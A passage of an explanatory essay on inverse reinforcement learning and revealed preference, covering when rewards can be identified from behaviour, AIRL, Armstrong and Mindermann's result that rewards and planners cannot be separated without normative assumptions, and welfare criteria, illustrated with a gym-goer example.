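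Without that assumption, the second record tells the observer little about the first. Liu and Lin's *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) makes the same point about firms. If payoffs differ between markets, each market is a separate problem. The gym member might also come to resent a bus company that lets her down, in which case the change meant to reveal her reward would have altered it. Payments to women in Mexican cities seem to have similarly changed the preferences that economists inferred for whole families.

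Even when the assumption holds, the two environments may be too similar to be useful. If 1 per cent of trips failed instead of half, the matrix would still have rank three, but the man who likes the workout would travel only 0.3 percentage points less often than the man who likes the ride. An observer would need more than 100,000 evenings, or about 300 years, to detect the difference with any confidence.

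Liu and Lin found this problem in data on competition between American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the route-quarters they examined, so the data contained little evidence of how American behaves when Southwest is absent. The best-measured effect of this rivalry on American's payoffs, among those that passed the rank test, still had a range of plausible values about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. They calculate that narrowing it to that width would take about 35 times as much information.

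### Liking the weather

Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the model, such as the weather. Suppose the gym member enjoys sunny evenings wherever she spends them, so her reward includes a bonus of 1 for each. She can't affect the weather, so she gets the same bonus whatever she decides, and it never alters her choices. Watching her in a town with a different climate wouldn't reveal it either.

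One solution is to restrict the form of the reward. In a standard model of how firms invest, productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions, and Rolland and colleagues confirmed that the firm's choices in two environments left the reward ambiguous. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could determine the three weights exactly. The assumption makes sense for a firm because accountants can list what goes into its profits. It would be harder to list in advance everything that matters to a person about an evening.

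### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate the reward from the shaping term with *adversarial* methods. One program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, while the imitator learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used this idea in generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Its discriminator gives the imitator a kind of reward, but this reward depends on the environment in which the expert acted.

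In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, to recover a reward that would transfer. Their discriminator gives each move from $s$ to $s'$ a score

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

and estimates the probability that the move came from the expert as $e^f / (e^f + \pi(a \mid s))$, where $\pi$ is the imitator's policy. The hope is that $g$ will be the reward and $h$ will absorb the shaping. If the imitator ends up matching the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, so its estimate is one half and $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Adversarial training has then recovered the logarithm of the policy, which the observer could have calculated by counting. To learn anything more, he needs a reason why only one choice of $g$ and $h$ adds up to it.

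Kang gives four conditions that together guarantee a single answer: the reward depends only on the state, each action has one certain outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact optimum. For the gym member, the first condition means that the reward in a given state must be the same whether she stays in or travels. Only one such function fits her record, apart from a constant, and it gives 0 to being at home and about 0.89 to being at the gym. The method reaches a single answer because it assumes that nobody likes or dislikes the journey.

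Treating the journey as a state, with its own reward for being on the bus, does not repair this, because the connection condition then fails. The condition requires chains of states in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from a common starting point. From home she can reach either the sofa or the bus, so her choice there is informative. From the bus she can reach only the gym, so nothing she does shows whether she values the ride or the destination. Lowering the reward for the bus by 0.9 and raising the reward for the gym by 1 leaves her behaviour unchanged. To tell which she values, the observer would need to see whether she ever gets off early.

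Certainty about outcomes also matters. If the bus is unreliable, the score for setting out depends on whether she arrives, but the probability that she sets out can't depend on that later event.

Fu, Luo and Levine tested AIRL on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. After the algorithm had learned from an intact ant, they disabled two of the ant's legs, which changed the transition law. Rawat and Rust report that the ant trained with GAIL failed completely, whereas the ant trained with AIRL's reward learned a new crawling gait. This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer when copied behaviour can't. But the task suits AIRL, because the goal of moving forward depends much more on where the body goes than on which legs push it. Geng and colleagues object that in many economic settings the reward depends on the action and the outcomes are uncertain.

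*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies AIRL to households, whose only action in the model is to change how much electricity they use from one period to the next. The researchers treat the learned function as a compact representation of consumption, not as a direct psychological measure of household preferences. Their caution seems right because the state includes an index of outdoor heat and cold, which households can't control, so their electricity use can't reveal how much they mind a heatwave in itself.

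### Leaving a story unfinished

The option to quit permanently can be a more convincing anchor than an evening at home. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to readers of serialized fiction. The reward in the study depends on the action as well as the state, so Lee and colleagues couldn't rely on Fu, Luo and Levine's guarantee. Instead, they assumed that abandoning a series has a reward of 0 and leads to a state that is worth 0 from then on.

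This makes the earlier equation very simple, because nothing follows the anchor action. The value of having reached a given point in the story is $-\log \pi(\text{exit} \mid s)$, so it depends only on how many readers give up there. Suppose 5 per cent of readers leave instead of reading episode 10, and 2 per cent of those who continue leave before episode 11. Having reached episode 10 is worth about 3.0, and having reached episode 11 is worth about 3.9. If readers discount at 0.9, the reward for reading episode 10, including its price, is

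$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} - 0.9 \times 3.9,$$

or about −0.6. They are paying for a weak episode to find out what happens next.

Lee and colleagues used neural networks to include the chapters' text in the state, and allowed for different kinds of reader. The method alternates between sorting people into groups and updating each group's reward and policy, according to econirl's software documentation page *AIRL-Het*. Lee and colleagues then simulated different prices and concluded that free access can help readers who are willing to pay a lot get through weaker episodes, and so increase later purchases. They recommend putting paywalls at the most engaging episodes.

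The exit is a credible anchor here because a reader who stops for good gets nothing more from the series, and her life afterward probably doesn't depend on which episode she stopped at. The assumption is weaker if she can come back. econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*, which uses artificial data, makes exit permanent and has a separate wait action that lets readers keep their place at no cost. In a real log, a reader who stopped in March and will return in June looks the same as one who has left for good.

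Cliffhangers are another difficulty. Suppose that a reader who gives up just after a cliffhanger feels frustration equal to a reward of −1. The model sets this reward to 0, so it will overestimate the reward for reading the next episode by 1 and underestimate the reward for the episode that ended in the cliffhanger by 0.9. A publisher using these estimates might then ask the author for more episodes like the less rewarding of the two.

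Readers also don't know what the next episode will contain. Kang shows that an anchor gives adversarial IRL the correct reward when the outcome of each action is certain, but this result doesn't extend to uncertain outcomes. The exit may therefore be a good anchor even if the algorithm estimates the reward imperfectly.

### Forecasts that don't need the whole reward

Some predictions are the same whichever of the possible rewards is right. Suppose a friend offers a regular lift that raises the reward of travelling by 0.9, without changing how often trips succeed. The man who likes the workout now gets −0.1 from the journey, and the man who likes the ride gets 1.7. The same potential still converts one set of rewards into the other, so both men travel on 67 per cent of evenings and otherwise behave identically. For the same reason, the earlier forecast that a lift would take the reluctant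 member from 5 to 11 per cent doesn't depend on the assumption that a workout is worth 2 to her.

The change in reward has to be a known amount. If a new road halves both the journey and its reward, the size of the change depends on the original reward. The man who likes the workout goes from −1 to −0.5 and travels on 61 per cent of evenings, while the man who likes the ride goes from 0.8 to 0.4 and travels on 46 per cent. If the model is right about how readers respond to money, a publisher who raises the price of an episode makes a known change, like the friend with the lift, and the forecast of purchases holds even if the exit isn't really worth 0. A publisher who cuts the weak episodes changes which episodes follow which, and needs to know the rewards themselves.

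Van der Laan and colleagues prove that removing options is also safe if the remaining ones lead where they did before. A hospital that stops offering one treatment could therefore forecast which of the others its doctors would use, if the model of their behaviour is right. They also show that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits, if the transition law and discount factor stay the same. With the original rewards, always travelling is worth 4.21 at home and the member's actual behaviour is worth 2.87, leaving out the shocks. If the logarithm of her policy is the reward, the two figures are −3.34 and −4.68. The difference is 1.34 in both cases, even though the values change sign.

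The forecast may still hold when the transition law changes. Rolland and colleagues prove that records from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if watching someone in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. Similarly, the observer can predict how either man will respond to the friend's lift, so watching the response can't reveal which man is responding. The response to the unreliable bus does reveal this, because the observer couldn't have predicted it.

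In one of Rolland and colleagues' simulations, wind pushes an agent around a grid. The agent cannot affect the wind, so the reward remains ambiguous no matter how many experts the researchers observe. But after observing four experts in different winds, the researchers could compute the best behaviour for a new wind pattern.

### Predicting behaviour without measuring welfare

A researcher may forecast behaviour correctly and still not know the effect on welfare. Liu and Lin cite Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021), among others, for this distinction. A researcher who knows a firm's payoffs up to a constant can predict its best response to a given change, but doesn't know its absolute level of welfare.

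For some policies, only the change in welfare matters, and choices may reveal it. The lift raises the value of being at home from 7.55 to 11.06 for both gym members, if we count the shocks as real benefits. But the unreliable bus lowers the value of being at home to 5.37 for the man who likes the workout and raises it to 9.08 for the man who likes the ride. A bus company that wanted to compensate its passengers couldn't tell from their earlier trips which ones it had harmed.

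An observer can predict a person's behaviour exactly and still not know how a change affects her welfare. Suppose a gym member's town becomes rainier, and the observer has seen her in enough climates to predict exactly how often she will go to the gym. He still doesn't know how much worse off she is, because none of the choices he has seen shows how much she enjoys a sunny evening. To learn that from her behaviour, he would have to see her choose something that affects how much sun she gets, such as where to live.

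## What choices reveal when the person's rationality is unknown

An observer who knows that the gym member always takes the best action, given her rewards and shocks, can rule out most reward functions, though several may remain. If he doesn't know how well she chooses, he has to infer both her rewards and her errors from the same choices. He then can't rule out any reward function, even one that reverses everything she wants.

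### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by dividing a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner contains all her biases and limits and maps reward functions to policies, so her policy is $\pi = p(R)$. A rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while an impatient person's planner returns a policy that neglects later rewards.

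Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely, so further observation would add nothing. The observer's task is to find a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ that together produce $\pi$, which they call a *compatible* pair. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function, and therefore for the given one.

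The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the policy does so under some reward. The observer can therefore assume almost any theory of how the person chooses and still find a reward that fits her behaviour.

Suppose that the woman always stays at home. All the pairs in this table predict exactly that.

| Planner | Stay | Travel | Workout | What the pair implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
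| Rational, discounting at 0.9 | 0 | −2 | 2 | The journey isn't worth it to her |
| Hyperbolic, with $k = 1.5$ | 0 | −1 | 2 | She likes the gym but is impatient |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | She wants whatever she does |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | She dislikes whatever she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner is the one from the proof, which ignores the reward. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with the negative of that reward function.

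The same reversal works for any other explanation. For a planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that responds to each reward as $p$ would respond to its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, the original behaviour. For example, the behaviour of the impatient woman who likes the gym also fits a woman who hates exercise, enjoys the bus ride and reliably picks what is worse for her.

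That counterpart is implausible, but two opposite rewards can both be plausible explanations of the same choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently when she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

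The theorem still applies if the observer watches the woman in more environments. If he knew that she was rational, he could learn whether she liked the ride or the workout by seeing what she did when the bus was unreliable. But if he doesn't know this, he can include the bus's reliability in the state. Her policy then covers both reliable and unreliable buses, and the theorem applies to it as before.

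### How costly a wrong guess could be

A friend who has to act for the woman might hope to find a compromise that isn't too bad whichever reward is right. Define the *regret* of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $R$ as the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for a related problem in 2017. Whatever policy the friend follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

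To see why, let $M$ be the largest possible regret, and let $R_0$ be a reward under which it occurs, so that $M$ is the gap between the best and worst policies under $R_0$. The friend's policy falls short of the best by some amount under $R_0$. Under the reversed reward $-R_0$, every value changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the friend's policy falls short of that one. The two shortfalls add up to $M$, so at least one is $M/2$ or more.

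In the gym example, always travelling is worth 4.21 under the original rewards and −4.21 under their opposites, and always staying is worth 0 under both. If the friend tosses a coin each evening, this is worth 2.76 under the original rewards. His regret is then 1.45 if she likes the gym and 2.76 if she has the opposite rewards. Whatever he chooses, the two regrets add up to 4.21, so they can't both be smaller than about 2.1.

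This is a bound on the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is. A friend who thinks the reversed rewards have one chance in a million can ignore them. But he needs a reason to think so, and he can't get one from her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule seems to count against the indifferent planner, because the planner has to contain the woman's entire behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

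By this measure the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Any compatible pair produces the policy when we run the planner on the reward. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short instruction added, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit. To turn a program for the policy into a program for the indifferent planner, we only have to add "ignore the reward and return this". For any compatible pair $(p, R)$, then,

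$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is a constant that covers the added instructions. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Reversing an explanation adds only a couple of minus signs, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a contrived language could express the right answer in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express these operations briefly. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

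Simplicity favours the wrong answer only if the right pair is also much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that it is. They call this a conjecture and defend it informally, because a formal definition of the right pair would probably already solve the problem.

Their main argument is that a believable planner has to specify how large each error is and when it occurs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains those choices but doesn't label any as mistakes. The labels seem to be extra information, since people disagree about them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which gamble was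 rational after hearing an argument.

The simplicity rule fails only if the right pair isn't the shortest, as the conjecture claims. Under a common version of the rule, each extra bit of program halves a theory's initial probability, so a 20-bit difference makes one theory about a million times as probable as another. If $c$ is 20 bits, the proved results allow the right pair to be that much more probable than the degenerate ones.

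One reason to doubt the conjecture is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already contain her wants and a way of planning for them, as her brain may do. We would then only have to identify which part was which. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss something similar in the poker example. If we could read Alice's program and saw that it calculated the odds from the cards, we could conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know that a variable called "cards" referred to the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. The conjecture therefore seems plausible, but the case against simplicity is weaker than the first theorem.

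Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the observer looks for the simplest reward, he will choose the reward of zero, and if he looks for the simplest planner, he may well choose the greedy one. He could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But a planner that is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the other half could still meet this requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting the time a program takes to run doesn't solve the problem.

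### The smoker again

The degenerate pairs are artificial, and an observer could refuse to consider them. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, Bob, is a more realistic case, because he may value smoking or he may be addicted to it without valuing it.

Suppose that Bob buys a packet whenever the value he places on it plus the strength of his craving, both measured in pounds, is at least its price. He buys at any price up to £10. He may value a packet at £10 and have no craving, place no value on it and have a £10 craving, or think that each packet makes his life £5 worse and have a £15 craving. In all three cases, he will react the same way to every tax and discount.

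Even offering Bob an effective treatment, which would act on the craving alone, would not always reveal whether he values smoking. If he thinks that smoking makes his life worse, he should want the treatment. But if he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse, he will refuse it, as he would if he valued smoking.

If we gave him the treatment anyway and he stopped smoking, that would be good evidence of a craving, provided we knew that the treatment hadn't changed his values. Someone who thinks that he valued smoking could reply that it had. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL algorithms wouldn't find a person's true values even with data from an endless series of random counterfactual situations.

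The same problem arises when someone else has influenced the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a person whose behaviour changes after manipulation, which could be anything from a misleading advertisement to brain surgery. Her behaviour is compatible with her being rational and having new wants, but also with her having the same wants as before and acting against them. They suggest that we can recognise manipulation by the high regret it causes, but to calculate regret we must already know what she wanted.

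In practice, we can usually judge what people like Bob want, and we often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

### How far a weak assumption goes

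The observer can assume something weaker than perfect rationality. Some weak assumptions seem safe, such as that the woman isn't trying to make her life worse. This assumption excludes the reversed rewards but still allows the first two pairs in the table, which are the ones people would argue about.

He could assume instead that her errors cost her no more than a certain amount. Suppose he knows that an evening in is worth 0 to her, that a workout is worth 2 and that she discounts at 0.9, and let $x$ be the reward of the journey. Always travelling is then worth $(x + 1.8)/0.19$ at home, and always staying is worth 0. If her policy can fall short of the best by at most $L$, then

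$$x \le -1.8 + 0.19\,L.$$

With no allowance for error, the journey's reward is −1.8 or lower. Allowing a loss $L$ of 2, the value of one workout, raises the limit to −1.42. To allow for a reward of −1, the observer has to accept that she is losing 4.21, which is everything the gym could offer her.

Despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer can use a partial assumption to draw a partial conclusion about her preferences, and he can show exactly how the conclusion depends on the assumption. But he can't infer $L$ from her record of evenings. To justify setting it at 2 rather than 4.21, he needs other evidence about how she makes decisions.

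### Learning biases when the reward is known

One source of such evidence is a task where the observer already knows what the person wants. He can compare her behaviour with optimal behaviour, learn how she errs, and use this to interpret what she does in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated demonstrators that moved around grids of 196 squares, seven of which had positive or negative rewards. Some were optimal and others had biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would take them. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in all.

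The researchers used a neural network as the planner so that it could learn a wide range of biases. In the first method, they trained it to model the demonstrator's planning on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, which used no known rewards, they trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour. For comparison, they also fitted both without the initial training.

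They scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan collected. They also moved the walls and tested how often each method predicted the demonstrator's actions in the new layout.

| Method | True reward collected, average of all demonstrators | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume an optimal planner | 67% | 61% |
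| Assume a softmax planner | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method with the most accurate predictions of actions inferred an almost useless reward. It even predicted well in layouts it hadn't seen, so a researcher who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen it.

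Learning the planner was clearly better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues also found that the neural network planned imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner that assumed no bias collected 98 per cent of the possible reward, while the first method collected 87 per cent. They conclude that the loss from this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

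Their full results suggest that the grids were an easy test for a method that ignores bias. The exact planner also collected 96 per cent or more for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, and failed badly only for some of the noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can still work out which square is best. The gym member is harder to interpret because her bias keeps her from reaching the place she may like best.

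The method also assumes that a person plans the same way in tasks with known rewards as in tasks with unknown ones, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. A researcher might pay the woman to play a game and learn what mistakes she makes when she wants to win money, but she might make quite different ones on the sofa after work.

### Beliefs on the tennis court

False beliefs are part of the planner too, and an observer can trade them off against rewards in the same way. Suppose again that the woman always stays at home, that a workout is worth 2 and that she discounts at 0.9. Let $q$ be the chance that a trip succeeds, as she sees it. If she is otherwise rational, she stays at home whenever

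$$x + 1.8\,q \le 0.$$

An observer who thinks she trusts the bus must infer that the journey's value to her is −1.8 or lower. If she thinks only half of trips succeed, that value could be as high as −0.9. Her evenings at home are consistent with every combination of belief and value that satisfies the inequality.

Economists often remove this freedom by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Without that assumption, the observer has more unknowns than the choices can determine. Rawat and Rust count 11 unknowns for the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs in a model with two states and two actions in each, while the choice probabilities provide only two numbers.

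The other option is to assume that the reward is known and infer the beliefs. That assumption is more convincing in professional sport than in most of life. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether leading professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. Servers have to vary the direction so that the receiver can't prepare for it. If one way of serving wins more often than another, the server should use it more until the receiver adjusts and the advantage disappears. In equilibrium, therefore, every serving strategy should give the server the same chance of winning the game.

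Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They then modeled the service game as a Markov decision process, with the score as the state and the direction of the serve as the action, and calculated each server's best response. Using that strategy would have significantly raised most of the elite servers' chances of winning. GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, lists Federer, Nadal and Djokovic among the players who could have gained.

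Rawat and Rust explain how the same research leads to conclusions about beliefs. The researchers assume the server's reward is 1 if he wins the game and 0 if he loses. Because the reward is fixed, a different reward can't explain any departure from the best strategy, so they attribute it to mistaken beliefs about how each serve affects his chances of winning.

Knowing the reward helps an observer distinguish a mistaken belief from a preference. Suppose a server follows the softmax rule with a scale of 0.1, winning the point is worth 1 to him, and he serves to the right 60 per cent of the time. He then values serving to the right more than serving to the left by $0.1 \times \log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.04. If he cares only about winning, he believes that serving to the right wins about 4 percentage points more often. If the records show that it actually wins 4 percentage points less often, his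 belief is wrong by about 8 percentage points. But if he might also enjoy serving to the right, he could know the real odds and like that serve enough to accept a chance of winning 8 percentage points lower.

Even when the reward is known, the person's choices reveal only the difference between his two beliefs. He would choose the same way whether he thought his chances were 64 and 60 per cent or 54 and 50. Partly for this reason, the researchers also had to restrict the form that beliefs could take, a restriction Rawat and Rust consider reasonable in this case.

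The evidence that professionals make such mistakes is mixed. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction, while women's fitted it somewhat less well. The known reward is also an approximation. A server may be protecting a sore shoulder or saving his best serve for a more important game, and if the model omits these motives, their effects will show up as false beliefs. Still, assuming that a tennis player wants to win is much safer than assuming what a woman wants from an evening at home.

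### When errors reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a flawed chooser can be easier to interpret than a perfect one, provided the observer knows exactly what the flaws are.

A perfectly rational gym member without shocks travels every evening whether the journey has a reward of −1 or −0.5, so her behaviour can't show which reward is correct. Someone who follows the softmax rule at a scale of 1 travels on 53 per cent of evenings in the first case and 61 per cent in the second. An observer who knows the rule can tell the two rewards apart after enough evenings.

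Chan and colleagues simulated a range of biases by changing parts of Bellman's equation. An optimist, for example, overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted agent looked only a few steps ahead. They placed these agents in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions, and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from up to 30 actions. With 30 actions, every type of bias but one had some setting that led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how agents perceived gains and losses.

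They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. An observer who had watched this driver gave the true reward an average probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and the corresponding figure was about 50 per cent. (Both percentages are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's measure of error.)

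This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer in these simulations knew the planner. When Chan and colleagues made the observer wrongly assume that biased agents followed the softmax rule, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. An approximate model did much better. In many cases the observer needed only the right type of bias, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength, and a wrong model of short-sightedness was still better than none.

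Chan and colleagues didn't use real people because, to check an inference about someone's reward, they would need to know the reward already, and they could learn it only by making assumptions about that person's biases. If those assumptions were wrong, the experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake. Their results support modelling biases but can't show that a researcher has found the right biases.

### How accurate the model has to be

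No model of human choice will be exactly right, so a researcher needs to know which inaccuracies matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise condition. Let $f$ be the model that the observer assumes and $g$ the way in which the person really turns rewards into behaviour. With unlimited data, he infers a reward $R_H$ for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*),$$

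where $R^*$ is her true reward. They count his answer as good enough if $R_H$ and $R^*$ are equivalent, which can mean either that they have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. The model is robust to this kind of inaccuracy if the two rewards are equivalent whatever her true reward is.

Their result applies to finite models in which the observer would get a good enough answer if $f$ were right, and in which $f$ can produce every behaviour that $g$ produces. Under these conditions, $f$ is robust exactly when the person always behaves as $f$ would with some reward equivalent to her own. For example, $f$ may get the sizes of her rewards wrong as long as it preserves the ranking.

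An observer who assumes the wrong scale for the softmax rule passes this test. For the woman who travels on one evening in twenty, the earlier estimates of the journey were −3.25, −4.70 and −7.60 at scales of 0.5, 1 and 2. Adding the discounted workout makes a whole trip worth −1.45, −2.90 and −5.80. Each figure is twice the one before, so all three rank her policies in the same order. A friend could use any of them and give her the same advice, as long as the bus service didn't change.

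If she stays at home because she is impatient, the softmax model fails the test. At a scale of 1, its estimate of a trip's value is still −2.90. By her own evaluation, a trip may be worth 0.8. If so, the model reverses her ranking by placing always staying above always travelling.

Skalse and Abate's condition separates harmless inaccuracies from harmful ones, but doesn't measure how harmful they are. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that someone could construct a small bias in behaviour that leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

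The softmax rule shows how this can happen, because the inferred reward depends on the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the woman would go to the gym on one evening in 1,000, and a bias reduces this to one in a million. Her behaviour changes on fewer than one evening in 1,000, but at a scale of 1, with a reward of 2 for the workout, the inferred reward of the journey falls from −8.7 to −15.6. It would keep falling if the trips became rarer.

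More encouragingly, Hong and Bhatia also prove that, under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error. They checked their conclusions in control tasks with simulated and human data. To apply the guarantee to the gym member, however, the observer would need to know how far his model is from the way she really chooses. He can't learn that from her evenings at home, because the rational model and the impatient one both fit them perfectly.

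## When an inferred ranking supports a claim about value

This uncertainty hardly affects a prediction that the gym member will be at home next Monday, but it matters a great deal to a friend wondering whether to enrol her in a Monday class.

### Four claims

An observer might use the same log of evenings to support any of the four claims along the top of this table. The column under each claim lists what he has to assume to support it.

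| | She will stay at home on evenings like these | She would go more often if the bus improved | She ranks the gym above the sofa | The gym is better for her, or a friend should act as if it were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | They stay as they were | What she would believe about the new service | What she believed when she chose | She is right about what the gym would do for her |
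| Planner | None | A link from rewards to choices that survives the change | Which of her choices are errors | She is a good judge of her own interests |
| Stability | Her pattern of choice lasts | Her rewards don't change with the bus | She keeps one ranking while he observes her | She wouldn't reject the ranking later |
| Context | The same circumstances recur | The state includes whatever will affect her choice | Which occasions express her ranking | She formed the ranking in conditions that don't discredit it |
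| Authority | None | None | None | Why her ranking should guide anyone, and how it weighs against other people's claims |

An observer can test the forecasts by waiting to see whether they come true, or by seeing what happens when the bus improves. He can partly test the claim about her ranking by asking her or offering her other choices. But he can't test an assumption about authority by observing her behaviour, because that assumption concerns what someone should do with the evidence.

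The last column combines a claim about what would do her good with a claim about what her friend should do, and either can be true without the other. Her friend may be certain that the gym would do her good and still have no right to enroll her. He may also have a duty to do as she asks when it won't do her any good, for example if she lent him money and wants it back to buy cigarettes.

### Counting only the choices that never conflict

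Some economists try to reach conclusions about welfare without inferring a ranking at all. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation by the set of available options $X$ and an *ancillary condition* $d$. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses, but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the order of a list, which option is the default, and when the person decides. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options that she is willing to choose in that situation. Then $x$ is better for her than $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

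$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if}\quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every admissible } (X,d) \text{ in which } X \text{ contains both } x \text{ and } y.$$

Suppose the gym member could spend Monday evening at the gym, watching a film at home or working late at the office. A researcher sees what she picks when she has to commit on Sunday, and what she picks when she decides on Monday.

| Options | Deciding on Sunday | Deciding on Monday |
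| --- | --- | --- |
| Gym or film | Gym | Film |
| Gym or office | Gym | Gym |
| Film or office | Film | Film |
| All three | Gym | Film |

She never works late when she could go to the gym or see a film, so both are better for her than working late. The criterion doesn't rank the gym against the film, because she has chosen each when the other was available. A friend could therefore use it to advise her to leave the office, but not to recommend one of the two over the other.

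Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion never produces a cycle, however inconsistent the choices are. Suppose the gym were better than the film, the film better than the office and the office better than the gym. Offered all three, she would have to choose one while a better one was available, which the definition rules out. They also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice she made in an admissible situation.

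This approach seems to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it uses neither a planner nor a reward function. If a woman who likes the gym but is impatient makes the same choices as one who hates it and reliably picks what is worse for her, both get the same verdicts. But the verdicts are the same only because Bernheim and Rangel assume that choosing an option counts in its favour. If the second woman really existed, every verdict about her would be backwards. Bernheim and Rangel make this normative assumption openly, adopting the view that choices are a proper guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

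### Which choices are admissible?

The friend could find that the gym is better by leaving out Monday's column of the table, or that the film is better by leaving out Sunday's. But either the earlier or the later decision could be the better guide, as with the woman who asked for an anaesthetic during labour, and Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't settle which one is.

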